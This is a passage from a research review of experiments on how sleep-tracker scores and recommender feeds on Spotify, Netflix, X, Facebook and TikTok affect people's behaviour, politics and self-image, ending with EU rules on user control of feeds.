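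Ines could therefore read a low score at seven, feel tired all afternoon and still do her work as well as usual. Gavriloff and colleagues' study is better evidence of deference than the student experiments because it measured how people felt before and after the reading. But no group received a true reading or no reading at all, so it isn't clear how much the bad results lowered people's alertness and how much the good results raised it.

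In a later experiment, false sleep scores did not seem to affect people much. In *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal* (2022), Robson, Ellis and Elder asked volunteers with no reported sleep problems to keep a sleep diary for a week. Each volunteer was then emailed a score supposedly calculated from the diary, either 92 out of 100 with a smiling face or 22 with an unhappy one. Over the following week, the 46 people with complete data showed no significant difference in how long they thought they slept, how anxious they felt, or how much their minds raced at bedtime. People who received a 22 reported sleeping about eight minutes longer than the week before, and those who received a 92 reported sleeping about thirteen minutes longer.

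This null result does not contradict the insomnia studies, because Robson and colleagues looked for effects on later nights, while the earlier researchers asked how people felt the same day. The volunteers also received the score only once and may not have believed it, since someone who has just recorded seven good nights has reason to distrust a score of 22. The researchers described the volunteers as healthy sleepers, but they averaged 9.3 on a standard sleep questionnaire, where a score above 5 usually indicates poor sleep. The study is therefore weak evidence that bad scores don't affect good sleepers.

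None of these experiments tested whether people changed how they saw themselves as sleepers. Months of poor scores might persuade someone that she is a bad sleeper, but researchers could hardly justify deceiving people about their health for that long. Draganich and Erdal told the students the truth as soon as the tests were over.

### True readings and a settled belief

People with insomnia may have believed for years that they are bad sleepers, and they often judge their sleep differently from a sensor. An accurate reading might therefore weaken a belief that a false reading would reinforce. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, mentions an earlier study in which people with insomnia overestimated how long they took to fall asleep. They became less anxious about sleep when a motion sensor showed them that they had overestimated.

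*Does providing feedback and guidance on sleep perceptions using sleep wearables* describes a larger test of this idea. Researchers randomly assigned 113 people with insomnia symptoms to one of two five-week programmes. One group tracked their sleep with a Fitbit and a headband that recorded brain waves, and received help interpreting the results. The other learned about sleep and good sleeping habits. At the end, the group with the devices had less severe insomnia symptoms.

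These people received both readings and explanations, so the trial can't show how much either contributed. People who get a sleep score from a watch usually have no one to explain that a wrist sensor can miss time awake, or that one bad night is ordinary. The trial measured symptoms, so it also can't show whether anyone stopped thinking of themselves as a bad sleeper.

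## Field experiments on working recommender systems

In field experiments on recommender systems, researchers change how a platform ranks items for randomly chosen users and compare them with users whose feeds are unchanged. They change the ranking because a feed, unlike a step count, has no single number to falsify. The experiments run on real products, so they can show whether the feedback loops that modellers describe occur in practice. The largest have measured what people play, how long they stay on the platform and what they think about politics. None of these asked people what sort of person they were, though some asked which party they supported.

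### Ten podcasts to try

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, analysed a two-week experiment that Spotify ran in spring 2019 on 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the app. Their home screens had a row of ten suggested podcasts near the top. For just under half of the users, a model chose the ten by using their music listening, age and similar details to predict which podcasts they would follow. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of their gender, age group and country.

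The personalised rows raised podcast streams per user by 28.90 percent. All of the increase came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. Among users who played at least one podcast, each person's listening was 11.51 percent less diverse with the personalised rows, but diversity across listeners was 5.96 percent higher.

A small invented example shows how both can happen. Ines and her neighbour each play four episodes. Holtz and colleagues measured the diversity of one person's listening by its Shannon entropy:

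Diversity = −(sum of s × ln s over all categories)

Here s is the share of her listening that falls in a category, and ln is the natural logarithm. The result is zero if she listens to only one category, and it rises as she spreads her listening more evenly across more categories.

| Suggestions | Ines plays | Her neighbour plays | Diversity within each | Categories in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
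| Popular | 2 comedy, 1 crime, 1 news | 2 comedy, 1 crime, 1 news | 1.04 | 3 |
| Personalised | 3 sport, 1 comedy | 3 music, 1 comedy | 0.56 | 1 |

With personalised suggestions, each listener hears a narrower range and has less in common with other listeners. The two-topic model produced the same two results when the feed favoured what a person already preferred.

The growing difference between listeners is partly due to the comparison group. Everyone in that group who shared an age bracket, gender and country saw the same ten podcasts, so almost any personalised list would have made people less alike. Spotify didn't show the row to some users, but Holtz and colleagues left them out of the analysis, so the results can't show whether people with personalised recommendations listened more narrowly or more widely than people without the row.

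The narrowing is also hard to interpret. A podcast can carry several category tags, and Holtz and colleagues divided each stream equally among them. One episode of a show with four tags scores 1.39 for diversity, the same as four episodes of four different single-tag shows. They couldn't tell how much of the fall came from people choosing shows with fewer tags. Personalisation also drew in new listeners, so the two groups contained different sorts of listeners. But among people who would have listened with or without it, the estimated fall was almost the same, at 11.29 percent.

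Personalised podcast suggestions raised average diversity by 21.16 percent when the analysis included everyone and counted non-listeners as having zero diversity. Someone who starts listening to podcasts and plays only ones about sport has narrow podcast habits, but she may have wider interests than before.

There is little sign that the suggestions changed anyone's tastes for long. Diversity was 17.70 percent lower for podcasts people started from the home screen, but only 3.31 percent lower for those they found elsewhere, for instance by searching. Over the eleven weeks after the experiment, the differences between the groups shrank quickly and some disappeared. If interests followed the feed as closely as they do in some models, more of the effect should have lasted. However, the treatment was light, because Spotify removed the row as soon as a user had played or followed any podcast and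 never updated the ten suggestions.

Four of the six authors worked at Spotify, though the main result is unfavorable to the company. Other experiments have had different results. Holtz and colleagues describe one by Lee and Hosanagar in which a recommender left individual diversity unchanged or slightly higher but made the whole group's purchases more concentrated. Lee and Hosanagar counted products instead of categories and used a different algorithm in a different setting. Whether a recommender narrows what a person consumes seems to depend on what it replaces and on what the researchers count.

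### Away from the biggest hits on Netflix

Netflix sometimes withholds its latest recommender improvements from a small share of subscribers to measure their effect. The November 2026 version of *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* analyses one of these tests, on 8.5 million subscribers between February and April 2025. For 60 days, one group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received each update as Netflix released it.

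The updates moved viewing away from the most popular 5 percent of titles. Nearly all of that viewing went to the moderately popular next 45 percent, and the least popular half hardly gained. A standard index of concentration fell by 5.7 percent for recommendations and 1.2 percent for plays. The index adds up the squares of all the titles' shares, which gives the chance that two plays picked at random are of the same title, so it is a fair measure of convergence, at least in which titles people watch. Subscribers with the updates also watched 0.37 percent more hours and 1.2 percent more different titles.

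This is good evidence that better recommenders don't have to lead everyone to the same few hits. It is less relevant to Chayka's complaint about cultural sameness, since a thousand moderately popular series could still look alike and have the same plot.

For each subscriber, the experiment recorded how her viewing divided between hits, moderately popular titles and obscure ones, and how many different titles she played. Neither measures how wide her interests are. Suppose Ines would have watched a hit comedy and a hit nature documentary, but the updated system leads her to three moderately popular crime dramas. She has watched more titles and fewer hits, but from a narrower range of genres. The shift towards moderately popular titles is compatible with either a narrower or a wider range of viewing.

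All six authors worked at Netflix during the project, and the company has a clear interest in showing that its recommendations spread viewing more widely. The experiment also compared two versions of a mature, personalised system, one with about two months' more engineering than the other, so it can't show what personalisation as a whole does to viewers.

An earlier Netflix study, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), addressed the larger question with a model of how subscribers choose. It predicted that random recommendations would cut engagement by 16 percent and barely increase the overall diversity of viewing. It also predicted that recommending whatever was popular, or returning to an older type of algorithm, would make viewing much less diverse. The researchers checked their model against an experiment that varied how often people saw particular categories, but no subscribers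 were given a random homepage. The prediction agrees with Spotify's result in one respect, which is that personalisation spreads people's choices more widely than a list of popular items does.

### A reminder to go to sleep

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) came closer to following a complete feedback loop than either company's experiment did. It studied a campaign that was meant to benefit the public but went wrong.

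One of China's largest short-video apps asked 28 celebrities to record clips, most of them under thirty seconds long, telling viewers it was late and they should go to bed. The app scores every video for every user. For about a week in the spring of 2022, it added a fixed bonus to the reminders' scores between one and five in the morning for a random tenth of users. The bonus made a reminder more likely to appear but didn't guarantee it, and the app removed the bonus for each user after showing them one reminder. The average user gets about 400 videos a day.

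Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the bonus group with 100,000 others. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75 percent higher in the bonus group, and total use was 2.18 percent higher. Eight weeks after the bonus ended, late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher.

Only 18 percent of the bonus group received a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the others. If the reminders account for the whole difference in late-night viewing between the groups, people who received one because of the bonus nearly doubled their late-night viewing. That is a very large response to one short clip about going to bed, and Luo and colleagues concluded that something had amplified it.

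Their explanation is that the recommender had been underestimating some users' interest in celebrities. Because it seldom showed them celebrity videos, it collected little evidence that could correct the mistake. The campaign showed them such a video anyway. Suppose Ines likes a certain comedian, but the app has never shown him to her. At two in the morning, the campaign shows her a video in which he tells her to go to sleep, and she watches to the end. The system records her interest and recommends similar videos the next night, which can keep her up.

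Some of the evidence for this is strong. People in the bonus group who never opened the app at night used it no more than their counterparts, which is what we would expect if the reminders caused the increase. Live-stream viewing, which the short-video ranking didn't control, did not change either. The effect continued for weeks after the app stopped promoting the reminders.

In the eight weeks after the campaign, games, anime and sport also made up a larger share of the recommendations in the bonus group's feeds, while books, cars and news made up a smaller one. The categories that gained most tended to be those that celebrity fans had been seeing before the campaign, as might happen if the system had reclassified some users as more like celebrity fans.

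An advertisement could have had a similar effect by making people keener on celebrities. To test this, Luo and colleagues separated what the app offered from how much of it people watched. The feed had shifted towards celebrity-related subjects, but users watched a larger proportion of what they were offered in almost every category, and the increase was not significantly greater in celebrity-related categories. The researchers think the recommender had also become better at choosing particular videos within each category.

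Other results fit the explanation poorly. In the weeks after the campaign, celebrity videos' share of recommendations rose by only 0.58 percent, from about 2.03 to 2.04 percent of the feed, while the share of games rose by 3.89 percent. If the system had just discovered a hidden interest in celebrities, it might have been expected to increase their share by more. Luo and colleagues also predicted that the feeds of people with a moderate amount of celebrity content would change most, because the system had the most to learn about them. The averages followed that pattern, but the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance.

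The researchers couldn't inspect what the recommender had learned, so they had to infer it from the feeds. They concede that the celebrities may have strengthened people's attachment to the app as a whole. Habit could also explain why the effect lasted. People who stayed up for a week may have kept doing so, and their feeds may have filled with whatever suits viewers at three in the morning. The system would still have been learning from behaviour, but the lasting change would have begun with the users. The experiment provides convincing evidence that the campaign backfired, but weaker evidence of why it continued to do so.

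Luo and colleagues describe the result as a better match between users and videos, but the model by Kleinberg and colleagues showed that viewing time can't establish this. Nobody asked these users whether they were glad to have stayed awake either, so the paper leaves open the effect on their welfare.

The Chinese app kept updating its recommendations and their effects lasted for two months, whereas the effects of Spotify's fixed suggestions soon faded. So when a new habit persists on a platform, the person may have changed, or the platform may still be recommending things that sustain the habit. Researchers can't tell which from viewing logs alone. A user who disliked the change could try to reverse it with controls like TikTok's, but she would have to notice it first.

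### Switching X's algorithm on and off

X's algorithm can have a lasting effect by changing which accounts users follow. X let people choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users to stay on one or the other, assigned at random, for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The 4,965 people who completed the final survey form the main sample.

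Before the experiment, 76 percent of participants used the algorithm and 24 percent did not, so the researchers could test the effects of both turning it on and turning it off. The table shows each effect in standard deviations, compared with people who stayed on the feed they already had.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
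| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Following conservative accounts | +0.17 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

The first five effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. For example, 33 percent of people who stayed on the chronological feed had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 41 percent of those who moved to the algorithm. Among people who started on the algorithm, the figure was about 40 percent whether or not they kept it. Too few participants can't explain the lack of significant effects from switching the algorithm off, because that comparison included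 about three times as many people as the other.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed users more posts from political activists and 58 percent fewer from news organisations. It also favoured conservative posts. People who were switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. Among participants whose feeds the researchers could record, those who had been given the algorithm had 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds.

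Suppose Ines has used the algorithm for three years and followed forty accounts it showed her. When an experimenter switches it off, the order of her feed changes, but the feed still includes posts from those forty accounts, so the algorithm still influences whose posts she sees.

This feedback loop depends on a deliberate choice to follow an account. Following is better evidence of what someone wants than watching a video for twelve seconds, though a person may also follow an activist to keep an eye on the opposition. The experiment doesn't prove that the new accounts changed people's opinions, because people followed the accounts and changed their opinions over the same seven weeks, and either could have come first. People who had chosen the chronological feed were also older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but these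 people may also have had a stronger wish for control that no survey recorded. Most of the change seems to have been among Republicans and independents, and the experiment covered only one platform in one summer.

### What the Facebook experiments could have missed

The results of switching the algorithm off agree with those of two earlier experiments on Meta's platforms, which academics ran with the company during the 2020 American election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. They spent much less time on the platforms, and saw more political and more untrustworthy content. Users' views on issues, feelings about the parties and political knowledge did not change significantly.

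In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) kept the algorithm but made it show less from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's politics. The study covered 23,377 users. Such sources supplied 36 percent of the content in the changed feeds, compared with 54 percent in the other group's feeds. After up to three months, the researchers found no measurable difference between the groups on any of eight sets of attitudes, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims.

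When users saw less like-minded content, most of what replaced it came from sources with no clear leaning, and little came from the other side. These users also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw. Their feeds had broadened a little, but their preference for like-minded content seems not to have weakened.

Nyhan and colleagues also used data on all active adult users in the United States to measure how much of what people saw already came from like-minded sources. For the median user, about half did, and 15 percent came from sources on the other side politically. Only one user in five got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. Politics made up about 7 percent of a typical feed, so even a drastic change in its political content would have left most of the feed unchanged.

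The Facebook experiments removed the algorithm for people who had used it for years. They are good evidence that removing it for three months does little to political attitudes, but weak evidence that it never had any influence. Critics of a technology often answer a null result by saying, like Marcuse, that the damage was already done. This is usually impossible to test, but Gauthier and colleagues could test a modest version of it on X, because a quarter of the users had opted out of the algorithm, and they found some support for it. Their result doesn't show that Facebook's algorithm had an earlier influence, because nobody has tested the effect of introducing it to Facebook users who weren't already using it.

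Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. The shifts in opinion on X were between 0.08 and 0.12, so the Facebook study could have missed effects of that size. The studies also measured different things. Several of the 2020 measures concerned hostility towards the other party, which didn't change on X either. The opinions that did change on X were about current events, on which people may have had less settled views.

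Meta staff helped run the 2020 experiments, but under the agreement the academics had the final say over the analysis and the company couldn't block publication.

### Six months of rewritten feeds

People's feelings about political parties can change when researchers choose which posts to promote or demote for that purpose. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. For ten days during the 2024 election campaign, they moved these posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users. Affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one, changed by about two degrees on a hundred-degree scale.

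*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment that ran for longer and on more platforms. For six months around the same election, the researchers gave 9,386 Americans a browser extension that could rearrange their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds. A control group kept the ordinary feeds, and the others each got one of five alternatives, some of which the researchers had selected through a competition. The first promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion. The second did the same and also demoted insults and outrage. The third looked for posts that contradicted political stereotypes, and the fourth for political posts that both Republicans and Democrats would probably find worthwhile. The fifth added news from reliable outlets.

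Taken together, the five reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each side of the experiment, the one with the altered feed would be less polarized about 51 times in 100. The gap between the parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees on the hundred-degree scale, which Stray and colleagues compare with two and a half years of the average increase in the United States. Both descriptions are accurate, but the comparison with the yearly increase makes the effect sound bigger because that increase is small.

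The new feeds had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or knowledge of the news. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the difference came from the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes. Perhaps people disliked having their expectations corrected or wanted the posts the extension had removed. Participants spent a little less time on Facebook and Reddit, and about twenty seconds a day more on X.

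The true effect on polarization could be larger. The extension worked only on computers, while people do most of their scrolling on phones, and a change across a whole platform might also alter what people post. The effect could also be smaller, because the researchers tested ten main outcomes, the polarization result only just passed the usual threshold for significance, and the last survey drew 3,739 responses. Still, two experiments have now shifted the same measure in the same direction, though two of the researchers worked on both. The null results of 2020 therefore don't mean that feeds can't change political feelings.

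### Party as an identity

Of everything these experiments measured, partisanship is closest to self-conception. "I'm a Republican" is partly a statement about who the speaker is and which group she belongs to, while "Inflation is the most important issue" is an opinion about the country. In the X experiment, several opinions changed but partisanship didn't. After seven weeks, people who had been switched to the algorithmic feed followed more conservative activists and thought worse of Zelensky than those who hadn't, but on average the two groups described their own politics in much the same way.

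This is evidence that a feed can change people's views without changing the party they identify with. It counts against the idea that people readily adopt an identity along with the content they see. If they did, following activists should have had at least a small effect on party identification.

Party allegiance is hard to shift in seven weeks, though. Most people acquire it over years and keep it through scandals and lost elections. Gauthier and colleagues themselves suggest that measures like this are too rigid to change over short periods. If feeds took five years to change political identities, the experiment would probably have produced the same null result.

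The label is also a crude summary of the identity behind it. Suppose Ines's American cousin has always voted Republican without giving it much thought. After a summer with the algorithmic feed, she might come to see being a Republican as the most important fact about her, or take her idea of what Republicans believe from the activists she now follows. Either would change how she sees herself, but she would still give the same answer when a survey asked for her party. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, people with altered feeds felt slightly cooler towards their own party as well as warmer towards the other. Asking only which party they belonged to would not have revealed that change in how they felt about their own group.

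The stability of party identification also reveals little about the rest of a person's self-image. The cousin has learned what her politics are from her parents, her neighbours and decades of elections, so a feed is only one source among many. Ines has far less to go on when she wonders whether she is an anxious person. Bem's theory would predict that outside evidence has the most influence in cases like hers, where a person's own signals are weak. Unlike party, the traits that shifted in the advertising experiments, such as having sophisticated tastes or caring about the environment, are not ones people have to declare when they register to vote.

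## Tests of how much control users have over their feeds

Suppose Ines tells her video app that she doesn't want anxiety videos, and they disappear. She has corrected how the app profiles her, and her feed no longer gives the impression that she is an anxious person. If the videos keep coming back whatever she does, she may begin to wonder whether she is one. This is one reason to want the controllable recommenders that Brown proposes.

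Control might also backfire. Summers and colleagues found that people took an ad more personally when they believed it reflected their own behaviour, so someone who has spent a month correcting her feed might treat whatever remains as an accurate portrait of herself. No study seems to have compared how people with and without control over a feed see themselves. Researchers have mostly tested whether the controls work and what people would choose to see with working controls.

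### Copying an account to test a button

Some TikTok users complain that the app ignores its "Not Interested" button. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested this with scripted accounts on simulated phones. To measure the button's effect, they needed to know what an account's feed would have contained if the button had not been pressed, so they made copies of accounts. They recorded the messages that an account sent to TikTok as it watched videos, altered them to look as if they came from a new account, and sent them again. TikTok then treated the new account as if it had watched the same videos. In a check of this method, four copies received about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than accounts with no history.

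They ran the experiment five times for each of three topics: cooking, fitness and sports betting. Each run had three phases of 200 videos.

1. An account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in the main feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest.
2. Some copies of that account skipped every video. Others watched the videos on the topic but marked each one "Not Interested".
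3. Half the copies carried on as before. The other half went back to watching the topic.

By the end of the first phase, cooking or sports betting made up 44.5 percent of the videos an account had seen, and fitness 38 percent. Accounts that skipped every video saw 8.5 percent cooking and 1.5 percent each of fitness and betting. The true share of cooking was probably higher, because the language model that sorted the videos missed about a fifth of the cooking videos.

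In a separate test with cooking alone, cooking videos made up 30.5 percent of the feed for copies that kept watching them, 16 percent for copies that skipped them, and 4.75 percent for copies that used "Not Interested." That last share was about the same as in a feed with no history of cooking videos. The fifteen full runs were less consistent.

| Topic | "Not Interested" beat skipping | Topic returned after skipping | Topic returned after "Not Interested" |
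|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Kaplan and colleagues recorded a "relapse" when an account that resumed watching a topic saw statistically significantly more of it than a copy of the account that kept rejecting it. With only 200 videos per account, seeing 12 videos on a topic rather than 4 would not have counted, so the table may miss smaller relapses. Betting may have returned less often partly because TikTok has fewer betting videos, which gave the accounts fewer chances to show renewed interest.

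Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?* (2026) reported that unwanted topics may reappear within minutes after a user stops pressing the "Not Interested" button. But the accounts where this happened had also started watching every video on the topic again. No account was used to test what happens when someone stops pressing the button but keeps skipping the videos.

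A feed that changes when a person's viewing changes may be just what she wants, but it fails her if she watches against her own wishes, as a recovering gambler might. "Not Interested" gives such a person useful protection, but in five of the fifteen runs, watching again overrode 200 videos' worth of rejections.

Unlike typical users, the scripted accounts had a single interest, never got bored, and never liked a video or followed anyone. A person who rejects cooking videos will probably start watching something else, which could push cooking out of her feed faster. But she would also be less persistent than a script, and she might never find the button, which TikTok puts behind a long press or in the Share menu. Kaplan and colleagues point out that their results don't contradict users who found the button useless, because a statistically significant fall in unwanted videos can still disappoint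 someone who wanted them gone.

### How people's feeds change over months

In real users' viewing histories, some subjects seem harder to remove from a feed than others. The Washington Post collected histories from nearly 900 American TikTok users, covering 14.8 million videos. Its journalists counted the videos on a subject among the 50 before and the 50 after a given video, and compared cases where the user watched that video almost to the end with cases where the user skipped it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’?* (2025), a reprint of the Post's article, it took an average of 1.3 skips to undo the effect of watching one video about cats or politics, and 2.2 for mental health. At that rate, Ines would have to skip 22 anxiety videos to undo the effect of watching ten to the end.

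TikTok called the method incomplete, and the Post's calculation would indeed count the effects of some other actions as effects of viewing. For example, someone who finishes a video about anxiety may also search for more or follow its creator. Unlike the scripted accounts, which followed instructions, people also watch and skip videos for their own reasons.

One of the users, Amy Russell, recognised herself in videos about ADHD, and after two years of watching them she went to a doctor, who diagnosed it. She is glad of the diagnosis and considers the question settled, but she can't get rid of the videos, which made up about one in eleven of those she saw. In her case, the way she saw herself changed before she lost control of her feed.

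How narrow a feed becomes seems to depend heavily on who is watching. For *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), Baumann, Arora and colleagues ran scripted accounts that rewatched and liked every video about either gaming or food, and followed its creator. TikTok usually began to show more of the subject within the first 200 videos, or about an hour and a half of viewing. Over roughly a week, gaming made up 67 percent of the gaming accounts' feeds, and food made up 52 percent of the food accounts'.

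Accounts that saw more of their subject also saw fewer different hashtags. Baumann and colleagues suggest that personalisation may restrict people's exposure to new content. But gaming videos share hashtags with one another, so a feed with more gaming would almost automatically show less variety by this measure. Even in the most personalised feeds, about a third of the videos were off the subject. The study had no neutral accounts for comparison, because TikTok removed them.

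*Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) examined the viewing histories of 100 TikTok users, using a model that processes images and sound to sort 2.65 million videos into 100 groups, such as pets or people talking while they cook. On an average day, a user's feed covered about 52 of the groups, but the user spent half of their viewing time on five. About four of those five changed from one day to the next. Over 160 days, the median user's five favourite groups took up only 21 percent of viewing time.

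Some of that turnover would occur even if tastes never changed, since a few long videos can put a group into one day's top five. The daily share of the top five is better evidence, and it did not rise over the 160 days. It should have risen if feeds steadily narrowed what people watch, as in the two-topic model. But these users' viewing may have narrowed before the records began, and nobody knows how broadly they would have watched without personalisation. The groups are also coarse, so a user could move from pets to talk shows to cookery and hear about anxiety in all three.

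The histories also give some evidence against convergence. Over time, users were shown less popular videos, measured by likes. Newer videos have had less time to collect likes, which could explain part of this. But Baumann and colleagues recorded likes at the moment of viewing, and also found that videos matching an account's interests were less popular than the rest.

### Training a feed on purpose

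Engineers usually distinguish explicit feedback, such as pressing "Not Interested", from implicit feedback, such as watching or skipping, which they treat as natural behaviour. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 active users of apps such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and found that much of this implicit feedback was deliberate. People clicked on posts to get more like them, or skipped quickly to get fewer, which the researchers call intentional implicit feedback. They used buttons mainly to remove inappropriate posts and make the feed more relevant, and deliberate clicks and skips especially to make it more varied.

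The paper describes a student, Ariela, who finds her feeds becoming repetitive and starts skipping videos she would normally enjoy, hoping Douyin will offer her something else. A recommender cannot distinguish these skips from skips made out of boredom. Her strategy is another possible explanation for twelve seconds of viewing, besides those Brown lists. By Bem's reasoning, skips she makes to steer an algorithm reveal little about her attitudes. If she remembers why she skipped the videos, she has good reason not to treat her feed as a portrait of herself.

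The interviews show how people try to control their feeds, but not whether they succeed. Skipping videos worked for the scripted accounts. It is less clear that liking them works. In the histories that Masood and colleagues studied, the ten videos before a like were closer in content to the liked video than the ten after it. The same was true when people shared a video.

Likes may still have an effect. TikTok's website loads videos in batches of about five to eleven, so it may already have chosen the next few when a user presses the like button. The researchers looked only at the next hundred videos, about a third of a day's viewing for these users. Unlike Kaplan and colleagues, who copied accounts, they couldn't compare the feed with what it would have been without the like. Still, users who expect a like to change their feed at once will often be disappointed.

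### What people choose when someone asks them

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what Twitter showed people with what they said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking chose for each of 806 American users, along with the ten latest from accounts each user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

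Overall, users wanted the tweets the algorithm chose slightly more (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18). The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility towards either the reader's political opponents or the reader's own side, depending on who wrote them. They also made readers feel worse about their political opponents.

For political tweets, these results support Brown's claim that recommenders frustrate second-order desires, but for tweets in general they don't. The survey question is also only a rough measure of second-order desires, since someone might say yes to more celebrity gossip and still wish she didn't care about it.

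The researchers then took the same twenty or so tweets and built a third feed for each user from the ten that the user had rated highest. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness. It was also less partisan, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets by the other side. Nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's ranking.

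People with full control might therefore narrow their political reading. Marcuse would not have been surprised that people ask for what they are used to, but the experiment can't show where their preferences came from. It also gave them only twenty tweets to choose from, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. Readers might have welcomed civil tweets from political opponents if there had been any among them. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile one, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. So a platform can follow people's stated wishes and still influence what they see.

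### Fourteen people and a map of their viewing

People need to see a system's picture of them before they can correct it. Engelmann and colleagues could only ask people to imagine reading their profile. *Algorithmic Mirror* (Kondo, Dunnell and colleagues, 2025) showed 14 people something closer to a real profile. Each participant downloaded their YouTube history, which typically contained 20,000 to 40,000 videos and went back three years on average. Language models sorted the videos by topic, placed them on a map and wrote summaries of each area. During an hour-long session, participants could zoom in on a topic or watch the map change month by month.

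The map reminded ten of the 14 participants of things they had watched, including some they had forgotten. Nine thought the categories and summaries described their interests accurately, and 12 considered whether their viewing matched their goals. One compared YouTube to eating junk food without a mirror, and thought seeing the map might lead them to watch less. The map seems to have brought to mind a second-order desire, the wish to watch less.

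Another participant was surprised by the gap "between my perception and my actual self". This is the clearest sign in these studies of a person revising their self-conception, and it is also what worried Engelmann and colleagues. The participant treated a map of their viewing as their actual self, and their own idea of themselves as only a perception. But YouTube had recommended many of those videos, so the map partly recorded YouTube's choices. A third participant noticed this problem and asked whether the map had changed "because I changed it" or because of the algorithm.

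Some participants corrected the map. One found a category called "weight loss" and explained that the videos were about fitness. The corrections did not reach YouTube, because the map imitated a platform's conclusions and did not reveal the ones YouTube had drawn. The study was also small, all the participants had degrees, and the researchers did not check whether anyone watched differently afterwards. They also did not test how many participants would call someone else's map accurate, which would have been useful because people often accept vague descriptions of themselves.

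### The right to a feed without profiling

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users some control over their feeds. Under Article 27, platforms must disclose the main factors behind their recommendations and any ways users can change those factors. A platform that offers more than one kind of feed must let users switch at any time, using a control that is easy to reach from the feed. Article 38 requires the largest platforms, which the law firm Freshfields describes as those with over 45 million monthly users, to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, the automated analysis of a user's personal data. Many meet this requirement with a chronological list of posts from accounts the user follows.

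Platforms can comply in ways that make the option hard to use. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes a case that the Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom brought against Meta. Facebook and Instagram put users back on the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved between its sections. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ruled that this infringed users' autonomy and ordered Meta to preserve their choice. Meta changed the apps for Dutch users in January 2026. It lost an appeal in March and has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court.

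EDRi, a Brussels-based digital rights group, makes a similar accusation about YouTube in its *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026). It says that users can get recommendations without profiling only by switching off their watch history and losing the record of what they have watched, and that YouTube doesn't explain this when they open an account. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) has advised platforms to present the options equally and not to nudge people towards profiling.

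| Platform | Control | Limit | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Mark videos "Not Interested", block keywords, reset the feed, adjust 12 topics | Mental health is not one of the 12 topics | December 2025 |
| YouTube | Switch off watch history to avoid profiling | The user loses the history | February 2026 |
| Instagram | Edit a list of topics | The labels don't explain why the system chose a post | June 2026 |
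| Facebook and Instagram in the Netherlands | Choose a feed without profiling and stay on it | A Supreme Court appeal could reverse the change | July 2026 |

Only some of these controls let Ines correct the app's picture of her. A feed without profiling doesn't use that picture, but it doesn't let her change it either. It may also still include posts from accounts she found through the algorithm, as in the X experiment.

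No platform seems to have published how many people use the non-profiled option. In August 2025, the European Commission, which enforces the law against the largest platforms, was looking for researchers to find out how often users switch. The nearest figure comes from the X experiment, in which about a quarter of participants had already opted out of the algorithm, but people who volunteer for a study of X may not be typical users.

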